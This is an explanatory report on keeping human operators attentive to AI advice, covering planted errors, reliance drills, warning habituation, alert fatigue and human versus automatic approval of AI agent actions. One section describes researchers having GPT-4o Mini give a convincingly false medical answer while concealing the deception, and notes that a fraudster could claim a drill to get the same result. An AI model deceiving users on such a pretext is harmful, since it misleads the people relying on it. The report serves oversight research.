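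A screener could therefore achieve a high hit rate partly by learning to recognise projections. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that security could suffer if screeners look for signs of fakery instead of weapons. They still think the system serves its purpose, since about two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

Evidence that projection improves the detection of real threats is thin. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Catchpole and colleagues in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopted the system may also have had better training or equipment, and outside researchers cannot easily check because US performance data are classified. A guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security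 threats, warns that projected images may not yet look real enough to make screeners feel that threats are more common.

### Bursts of frequent targets

Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence that planted targets help people find rare ones. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage for guns and knives, which were rare in most of the session. Partway through, they inserted a short burst of images, half of which contained a target. People got feedback only during the burst, when they learned after each response whether they had been right and saw any target circled in red. Becker and colleagues report that the burst reduced the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

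*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) attributes this to a change in expectations. People got feedback only during the burst, so they used it to judge how common targets were. They became more willing to report a target and remained so after targets became rare again. Wolfe's group found this in the 2007 study and in a later one with newly trained airport security officers.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets must come in a burst to help. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. In the ordinary trials, one display in ten contained a T and students got no feedback. Some students also got a burst of 50 trials with feedback, and half of those trials contained a T. Others got 50 planted trials scattered through the session, each containing a T and followed by feedback. Both methods helped students find more of the rare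 targets in the ordinary trials, with no significant difference between them.

Scattered errors suit a workplace better because they let an employer see how performance changes during a shift. They also avoid a long spell in which the operator does no real work.

### What a planted error teaches people to find

In these experiments, planting targets did not help people find every kind of target. Becker and colleagues had another 160 students look for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students found more of that letter in the ordinary trials but no more of the other.

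An eye-tracking experiment suggested that this happened because planting changed where people looked first rather than how thoroughly they searched. When 80% of the planted targets were of one kind, people looked first at shapes that resembled it. Planting raised the share of targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, although they examined about as many shapes with planting as without it before deciding that a display contained no target.

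Becker and colleagues think planting may have made people better at telling targets from other shapes, because false alarms did not rise. But false alarms were so rare that they could not calculate sensitivity (d′) or the criterion. As in older vigilance experiments, a greater willingness to report targets might have increased hits without noticeably increasing false alarms.

A final experiment with 81 students tested whether feedback was necessary. Planting targets helped people find the kind that appeared in 80% of the planted trials, with or without feedback. Only people who got feedback also improved at finding the kind that appeared in the other 20%. Becker and colleagues recommend feedback, especially after a miss, because a planted target that someone overlooks can't affect how common they think targets are.

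A claims office that planted only wrong amounts might train operators to check amounts and overlook invoice dates. The office should plant the kinds of errors the software makes, including those in the unusual claims where the software fails most often. Records of past errors are a good source, but they include only the errors that someone found.

### Sixteen planted errors in 400 proposals

Signal detection theory predicts how much an ideal operator would change if errors became more common. Assume the operator has a d′ of 2 and that a missed error costs the same as a needless objection. At the usual 1% error rate, this operator needs evidence of at least 99 to 1 before objecting. With 16 planted errors there are 20 wrong proposals among 416, or 4.8%, and the required ratio falls to 396/20, or 19.8 to 1. The best criterion therefore falls as well:

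c* = ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.30 without planted errors

c* = ln(19.8)/2 ≈ 1.49 with them

The hit rate is Φ(d′/2 − c*), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The hit rate rises from about 10% to 31%. On average, the operator catches 1.2 of the four real errors, up from 0.4, and makes 2.5 needless objections, up from 0.2. The table also shows operators who give more weight to missed errors.

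| Cost the operator assigns to a missed error, relative to a needless objection | Real errors caught (of 4), without planting | Real errors caught, with planting | Needless objections (of 396), without planting | Needless objections, with planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 14 | 63 |
| 99 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 63 | 167 |

These figures depend on several assumptions:

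- The planted errors look exactly like real ones.
- The operator examines every proposal, knows the new error rate and adjusts fully to it.
- The operator's sensitivity stays the same.
- The operator cares as much about missing a planted error as a real one.

The last assumption may be the hardest to meet. If missing a planted error has no consequences, planting errors gives operators no added reason to object to the advice. An employer would have to count those misses against operators or reward them for catching the errors.

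If missed errors and needless objections really are equally harmful, planting errors makes matters worse. In the first row, the operator catches 0.9 more real errors but makes 2.3 more needless objections. That is worthwhile only if a missed error harms the employer more than about 2.7 times as much as a needless objection. Planting is useful when operators give missed errors too little weight, perhaps because the employer bears the loss. Multiplying the number of errors by five lowers the required evidence ratio as much as persuading operators that each missed error is five times as harmful.

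Planting errors can also make careful operators object too often. The operator in the last row would catch 0.5 more real errors but make just over 100 more needless objections, which is a net loss when a missed error is 99 times as bad as a needless objection. An employer should therefore measure how many errors operators already catch before deciding how many to plant.

The 16 extra proposals would take about 19 minutes of the shift, at 72 seconds each. Some employers could put the money for that time to better use. According to its full title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each image. Planted errors might still help a single reader, but a second reader can also catch kinds of errors nobody thought to plant.

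### Experiencing failures during training

An employer could expose operators to the software's failures before they start live work. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated life-support system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had an automated aid give some people wrong diagnoses during training. These people later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it might fail, though the training did not eliminate complacency.

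The aid both raised alarms and diagnosed faults, but the training taught people to question its diagnoses and not to consider whether it had missed a fault. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) summarises an earlier report by the same team, in which people who had seen wrong diagnoses did not monitor the system more closely while the aid reported no fault.

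Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite kind of training with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. For one group, the aid missed two of ten faults during training. The others were only warned that it could fail. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

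| Failure of the aid | Fooled after a warning only | Fooled after experiencing misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experiencing missed alarms in training greatly reduced errors of omission, but only for the first missed fault. By the second, the group that had only received a warning did nearly as well, apparently because they had learned the same lesson from the first. Training did not reduce errors of commission, and about three-quarters of each group accepted the wrong diagnosis. About a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at all the information needed to reject it.

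A single wrong diagnosis can have a longer effect. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 students use a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure (4.5%) accepted it, compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%). Their trust had recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. In the longest sessions, students who had seen an early failure viewed an average of 97.4% of the relevant information, compared with 92.0% for those who had not.

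The difference in accepted errors is based on only 11 people. Five of them had viewed everything they needed, but four of those five could not correctly recall it. More checking would not have helped these four unless they had also paid attention to what was on the screen.

These results need not contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Reichenbach and colleagues found a reduction, not complete prevention, and their students experienced a failure instead of only hearing about one. A sensible training set for the claims office would cover each kind of error the software makes, including fraudulent claims it failed to flag.

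### Reliance drills

Organisations can also use planted errors to check whether their staff depend too heavily on AI. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose exercises in which an organisation deliberately worsens an AI's advice and observes whether people follow it. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees.

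Hunter and colleagues' procedure has five steps. The organisation decides what mistakes to introduce, assesses the risks, runs the drill, checks whether it caused any harm, and then addresses over-reliance. They define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone, so the mistakes must be ones a competent person could avoid. They suggest varying the severity, because accepting a subtle mistake is weaker evidence of over-reliance than accepting an obvious one.

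Hunter and colleagues give the example of doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. About one email in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error. The system would stop a doctor from sending it, point out the mistake, and record possible over-reliance.

Planting one error per thousand proposals would raise the error rate in the claims office from 1% to about 1.1%, so drills at that rate measure checking but barely change how common errors are. Collecting 100 results on one operator would take 250 shifts, but an office of 50 operators would have that many after five days. The organisation would learn how often errors get through and which kinds, but little about any one person, since even an operator who catches three-quarters of errors will fail one drill in four.

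The overall result can still guide a decision. If a few people repeatedly miss obvious errors, they may need training. If nearly everyone misses them, the workload or the display is probably at fault, and Hunter and colleagues suggest changing how the organisation makes decisions or, in an extreme case, removing the AI.

One paper proposes, but does not run, a trial of whether drills with planted mistakes reduce over-reliance. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, one would have AI, and one would have AI with one or two planted mistakes followed by feedback. Comparing the two groups with AI would show whether the drills help and whether they make people reject good advice. The trial would need many planted mistakes across the groups to provide evidence about people who have used an advisor for months.

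### Harm, stress and lost trust

A planted error could cause the kind of loss it was meant to prevent if a claims operator accepts it and the office pays the claim. The office can avoid most of this risk by planting altered copies of claims it has already settled and blocking every payment on them. The ideal operator in the first row of the earlier table would accept about 11 of the 16 planted errors each shift. If planted and real errors cost the same, the block could fail on up to about 8% of those 11 before the losses exceeded the savings from catching 0.9 extra real errors.

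In some work, such failures are unacceptable. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills during emergencies and would never run them in live nuclear command and control, where even a brief deception could be catastrophic. A separate training exercise is safer but less realistic, since people may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

Planted errors can also lower trust in good advice. An operator who blamed the software for all 20 errors in a shift would think it was wrong 4.8% of the time instead of 1%. Telling operators immediately which errors were planted should prevent this, because they can then ignore those errors when judging the software. They would still have a reason to check the next proposal, since they could not know in advance whether it was planted. Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each drill to discourage people from rejecting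 sound advice.

Staff may also resent the practice. Hunter and colleagues warn that people who expect a trick at any moment may become anxious, and that some may switch to AI tools their employer does not monitor. Using the results to improve the work rather than to punish individuals would probably reduce both problems, though nobody seems to have tested this for reliance drills.

### May an AI advisor give wrong advice on purpose?

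Writing convincing errors by hand takes time, so Hunter and colleagues suggest having the AI generate them. They asked GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI language model, which disorder causes a particular heart sound. They told it to give a false answer as convincingly as possible without revealing that it was misleading the user. The model named a valve disorder. Without that instruction, it usually gave the correct answer, a hole between two chambers of the heart.

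Such an instruction conflicts with the rules AI companies publish for their models. In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models that they should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone they interact with, even with white lies. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what the model does but cannot exempt it from being honest with users. The rule covers only sincere assertions, so Claude may argue for a view it does not hold or play a part the user has set up. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to mislead users by default. Businesses and users can override this for purposes such as role-play, but not when the lie would harm users' interests or prevent them from making informed decisions.

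A secret drill seems to break Anthropic's rule, because the operator would take the wrong proposal as sincere. An operator who has agreed to receive some planted errors, and who learns about each one right after deciding, is more like someone who has set up a role-play. Both companies' exceptions might then apply, though Anthropic's fits less well because the operator does not know which proposals are part of the exercise.

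Consent has limits, however, because employees may feel unable to refuse, and patients or claimants affected by a leaked error have not agreed to it. The model also cannot reliably verify consent. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini that its false answer was part of a "helpful academic exercise", and a fraudster could make the same claim. A model that deliberately gives false answers whenever someone claims to be running a drill would be unsafe for other users.

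An employer can plant errors without asking the AI to deceive anyone. It can openly ask a model to write 16 plausible but wrong proposals for a test, as a teacher writes wrong options for an exam, and have separate software put them in the queue. Anthropic did something similar in its experiment on Claude Code, where researchers changed the text of a permission prompt but not the command itself. The employer would still mislead the operator for a minute or so, but it would have asked for permission first and could answer for the decision.

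## How prompts lose their effect, and when to show them

Prompts are messages, questions or interruptions meant to restore appropriate reliance. Researchers usually test them for less than an hour, but an operator who saw one on each of 400 claims per shift would see 88,000 in a working year of 220 shifts.

People can stop responding to a prompt because they have seen it many times. Psychologists call this habituation, and it can happen whether or not the prompt is useful. People can also decide to ignore a prompt because they have learned that it is usually a false alarm. A new design might regain the attention of an operator who has habituated, but it should do little for one who has correctly noticed that 99 prompts in 100 appear when the advisor's claim is sound.

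### Security warnings in a brain scanner

Computer security warnings are useful for studying habituation because people see the same few designs for years. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at such warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time they appear.

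*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 15 people over five days. Each day, the participants lay in a scanner and rated the seriousness of 40 warnings, each shown four times for three seconds. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others varied, appearing with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers mixed in new pictures to tell habituation from general tiredness.

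An eye tracker counted how many times people's gaze came to rest on each image, and the average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. The researchers estimated that each day's four viewings lowered the count by about 0.8 and a night without warnings restored about 0.4. Each repetition lowered the count by about 0.3 for unchanging warnings and 0.2 for changing ones, so variety slowed habituation but didn't stop it. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) also reports that changing warnings kept their advantage for five days, though this may be the same experiment.

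### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

Looking less at a warning is harmless if people still obey it, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 102 students downloaded and ranked three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The researchers had built the app store but told the students it was independent. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students were told to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and they passed a quiz on these rules.

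They saw about five warnings a day, and 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission.

| Warning design | Forbidden apps refused at the start | Forbidden apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

Some of this decline may have happened because students concluded that the rules didn't matter, since the apps were safe and ignoring a warning did them no harm. But both groups could learn this equally well, so the 21-point gap between them at the end is good evidence that the warnings' appearance matters in itself. The 11-point fall among students with changing warnings could have come from either cause.

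Students were also more likely to obey after at least a day without warnings, although that result is borderline (two-sided p = 0.06). Another 32 students dropped out within about the first week. The researchers needed 16 designs to keep the warnings fresh for three weeks, so an employer would need many more for a year.

Habituation can also make people miss new information. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A claims operator who has dismissed "Check the invoice date" a hundred times may dismiss "Check the bank account" just as quickly.

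### Alert fatigue in clinics

Medical software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and overdue tests, and doctors dismiss most of these alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, cites a study of two large medical centres in which doctors overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. People in medicine call this alert fatigue, a term that covers both responding less to alerts after seeing many of them and deciding for a reason to ignore them.

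Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate possible causes using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Half of the clinicians accepted fewer than 20% of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. Their acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference.

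If habituation were the main cause, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall. Ancker and colleagues had enough data to follow six new reminders, and only one, for flu vaccination, showed this pattern. Its acceptance probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample. These clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have habituated to reminders in general before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

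*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence of habit. The study covered one new alert at a Singapore hospital, a question about whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. The alert returned every time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone answered it. Doctors dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts, most of them within three seconds. They spent an average of 5.9 seconds on the alert at the first exposure and 2.4 seconds at the 60th.

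Wang and colleagues calculated each doctor's habit strength, H, with a formula that updates after every alert:

new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly habits form. With α at 0.05, twenty dismissals in a row raise habit strength H from 0 to 0.64. Answering one alert then lowers it only to 0.61. When a doctor's habit strength was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64 to 81% higher.

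Habit is a plausible explanation, but H is only a weighted record of past dismissals. A doctor who knows that a patient needs the catheter has good reason to dismiss the alert each time, and doesn't need six seconds to read familiar text. So quick dismissals alone can't show that a prompt has stopped working.

### When ignoring a prompt is sensible

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed medical records and found that only 7.3% of a system's medication alerts were clinically appropriate. Doctors responded inappropriately to 6% of the alerts. Doctors who ignored an alert were therefore usually right to do so.

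People adjust to how often alarms are true. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often followed alarms without checking them when a larger share of the alarms were true. They also relied more on the absence of an alarm when it more often meant that nothing was wrong. Schuler describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which people ignored many alarms if few were true and they had no way to verify them. When people could look at the underlying evidence, they ignored far fewer, though a heavier workload made them ignore alarms again.

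If operators rarely respond to prompts, an office should find out how often the prompts are right before redesigning them. If only 1% are right, making them brighter could waste more of the operators' time. Making the evidence quick to check is more promising, because operators would then spend less time on each false alarm.

The timing of a prompt also matters. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* opened a patient's chart with a specific goal and did not want to deal with something else first. In the claims office, a prompt about an invoice would fit the work better when the operator is about to accept the payment than when the claim first opens.

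### Drivers who learned the reminder's timing

People may keep responding to a prompt but learn to do only the minimum. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, studied this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by following 14 drivers who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep supervising it.

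The car monitored drivers' attention by sensing small turns of the steering wheel. If it sensed none for too long, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did not respond, it added tones, then slowed down and disabled Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders.

| Reminders per 1,000 miles | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
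|---|---|---|---|
| Ended at the first stage | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Went further | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put them back in both the first and the last week, so their response had not weakened. But they had learned how long they could ignore the car before it did something they disliked. By the fourth week, they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder ended, and around first-stage reminders they spent more of their time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving (each up nine percentage points).

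The reminders were of some use, because the long lapses that led to louder alerts became rarer. Drivers lost access to Autopilot nine times in the first week and once in the fourth. Most of these lockouts involved one driver, though, and the study had no comparison group without reminders. The drivers were also getting used to a new car, which may have made them more relaxed.

Many reminders were false alarms by the system's own standard. Where the video was clear enough to judge, drivers already had a hand on the wheel before 52% of the first-stage reminders. The reminders also distracted drivers. They looked towards the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% during it, because they turned to the screen to read it.

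In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the institute's president, David Harkey, blames the reminders' training, because drivers who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do just that. A claims office that requires operators to open a file before paying may similarly teach them to open and close it without reading it.

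### When to show 20 prompts

Suppose the claims office can show about 20 prompts per shift. It could show one on every 20th proposal, choose one proposal in 20 at random, or save the prompts for proposals that seem likely to be wrong. For the last option, it might use a detector, such as a second piece of software that flags 80% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones. The detector would flag, on average, 3.2 of the four wrong proposals and 19.8 of the 396 right ones, for a total of 23 prompts.

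| Timing | Prompts per shift | Prompts that meet an error | Share of prompts that meet an error | Errors without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20th proposal | 20 | 0.2 | 1% | 3.8 |
| One in 20 at random | 20 | 0.2 | 1% | 3.8 |
| The 20 unusual claims | 20 | 3 | 15% | 1 |
| Detector | 23 | 3.2 | 14% | 0.8 |

The detector's prompts are about 14 times as likely to coincide with an error as fixed or random ones. A simple rule that selects the 20 unusual claims from the earlier example does almost as well, so an employer who knows where the software tends to fail may not need a detector.

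Another weakness of fixed timing is that people can learn it, as the drivers did. Random timing prevents this, but if the prompt appears before the operator decides, they can still check the claims with a prompt and skip the others. Random selection discourages skipping only if the operator must decide before knowing which claims someone will review.

Responding to the detector's prompts may also save operators time. In an earlier example, checking saved operators their own time only if more than 10% of proposals were wrong. About 14% of the detector's prompts appear on wrong proposals, compared with 1% of fixed or random prompts. But if the detector flagged 10% of right proposals instead of 5%, it would produce 43 prompts, only 7.5% of them on wrong proposals, and operators would save themselves time by ignoring them.

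Habituation could reduce the benefit even if the detector stayed accurate. If operators obeyed its prompts as often as the students obeyed unchanging warnings, and caught every error when they obeyed, they would catch 2.8 of the 3.2 flagged errors at first and 1.8 after three weeks. If the prompts' design varied, they might still catch 2.4 after three weeks. The students' task was very different, so these numbers only illustrate how large the loss could be.

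### The errors a detector leaves unflagged

Operators who get used to the detector may treat unflagged proposals as safe. The next table shows how this would affect operators who caught different shares of errors before the office introduced the detector, assuming they catch every error it flags.

| Errors caught before the detector (of 4) | With the detector, if other checking stays the same | With the detector, if operators accept unflagged claims unread |
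|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (25%) | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 2.0 (50%) | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 3.6 (90%) | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Operators who used to catch less than 80% of errors would do better with the detector even if they relied on it completely. Such reliance would make operators who used to catch more than 80% do worse, because they would miss the 0.8 errors per shift that the detector doesn't flag.

Relying on the detector could still be the right decision. The 377 unflagged proposals contain 0.8 errors on average, or about one in 470. Checking them all would take 377 minutes and, if a missed error loses 200 minutes, would save only 160. In that case, an employer should accept the errors and use the time elsewhere, but probably should not if a missed error could injure someone.

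The greater danger is that the detector gets worse without anyone noticing. Suppose a new kind of fraud appears, and the detector now flags only 40% of wrong proposals. It would miss 2.4 errors per shift, and checking every unflagged claim would save more time than it took, but operators who no longer read those claims would not find out that the detector had gotten worse.

Random checks catch few errors, but they can show when the detector has deteriorated. If an office with 50 operators had someone re-examine 20 unflagged claims from each operator's shift, it would review 1,000 claims a day. These would contain about two errors a day while the detector worked as expected, and about six after it deteriorated. The office should be able to see the difference within a week. At a minute per claim, the checks would take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day. A smaller sample would take less time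 but reveal the change more slowly.

### Should people make routine checks at all?

Some people argue that employers should stop trying to keep operators attentive to hundreds of routine decisions. They would have automatic checks handle routine cases and give people fewer, more important decisions.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands provides some of the strongest evidence for this. The automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and testers who saw those 116 blocked only six. Requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Developers protecting their own systems might have blocked more.

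Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

Routine approval is expensive too. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the costs that rise with use for an AI agent serving bank customers. Pan recommends sending decisions to people based on their effect on customers, the money at risk, how easily someone could reverse them and how uncertain they are. This is an opinion piece, and Pan's company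 sells to businesses building AI, but the advice is sensible.

People may also search better when errors are more common. At the miss rates from the visual search experiment described earlier (30% for rare targets and 16% for more common ones), an operator who read all 400 claims would catch 2.8 errors, while one who read only the 23 flagged claims, about one-seventeenth of the total, would catch about 2.7.

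The main drawback of showing operators only flagged claims is that they get little practice with ordinary ones, which they need to recognise what is odd about the flagged ones. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend regular work without AI. The lost practice could matter most when the automatic check fails. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after its automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge an agent that is behaving unusually, perhaps after weeks without judging one.

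People might also trust the automatic check too much, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A reasonable compromise is to let automatic checks handle most routine cases and send people the risky or uncertain ones, along with some randomly chosen ordinary cases to keep them in practice and test the check. This should work well where people can reverse mistakes and the office can measure how often the check fails, because without that measurement the employer would just overtrust the check instead of the original advisor.

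### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act limits how far an employer can go in this direction. Article 14 applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

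Under Article 14, oversight should be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A person does not generally have to approve every output, which leaves room for automatic checks on routine cases. But an employer could hardly claim effective oversight if its staff saw only flagged cases and could not examine or reverse the rest. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so letting their skills fade could become a legal problem as well as a practical one.

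The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, so an automatic check could not replace them.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The imagined claims software might not count as high-risk, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies and does not mention the payment of claims.

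### Choosing, timing and retiring prompts

The evidence supports the following procedure, though nobody appears to have tested it as a whole:

1. Find out why operators miss errors. Plant some errors and record whether operators open the files. If they open the files but miss more errors late in the shift, try breaks or changes of task first. If they leave files unopened, compare their estimate of the error rate with an audit. If the estimate is accurate, they may lack time or a personal reason to check, and a prompt about reliability is unlikely to help.
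2. Decide whether a prompt could pay for itself. Multiply the share of prompts that will meet an error by the increase in the chance of catching it and by the loss from a missed error. The result should exceed the time that each prompt takes, including any check that follows.
3. Show the prompt on the riskiest cases, just before the operator accepts the proposal. Name one piece of evidence that the operator can check quickly.
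4. Review a random sample of the other cases after the decision, to find errors that the trigger misses.
5. Keep testing the prompt. Plant errors of the kind that would normally trigger it, show the prompt on a random half of them, and compare how many operators catch with and without it.
6. Set a date for reviewing the prompt before introducing it, and remove it if it no longer makes a worthwhile difference.

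For the second step, suppose a prompt and the resulting check take a minute and a half, and a missed error wastes 200 minutes. A prompt on every 20th claim would have to raise the chance of catching an error by 75 percentage points to be worthwhile. A prompt triggered by the detector would have to raise it by only about five points.

The comparison in the fifth step is the most direct test of whether a prompt still works. If operators caught 75% of planted errors with the prompt and 50% without it, the office would need about 58 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 50 operators each saw one planted error a day, collecting enough data would take three days.

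Other measurements help explain why a prompt has become less effective:

| Measurement | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that meet an error | Falls too low to repay the time | Narrow the trigger or remove the prompt |
| Files opened after a prompt | Falls although prompts are right as often as before | Show fewer prompts and change their appearance |
| Time spent on the file after a prompt | Falls along with the share of planted errors caught | Ask about a specific detail in the file |
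| Errors in the random sample of unflagged cases | Rises | Repair the detector and check more widely until it works |
| Needless objections | Rises without more errors caught | Make the prompt more specific or remove it |

If operators catch planted errors equally often with and without the prompt, one new design is worth testing, because they may have habituated to the current one. If the new design also makes no difference, the office should remove the prompt. Keeping it would take up operators' time and could make them less likely to respond to the prompts that still work.
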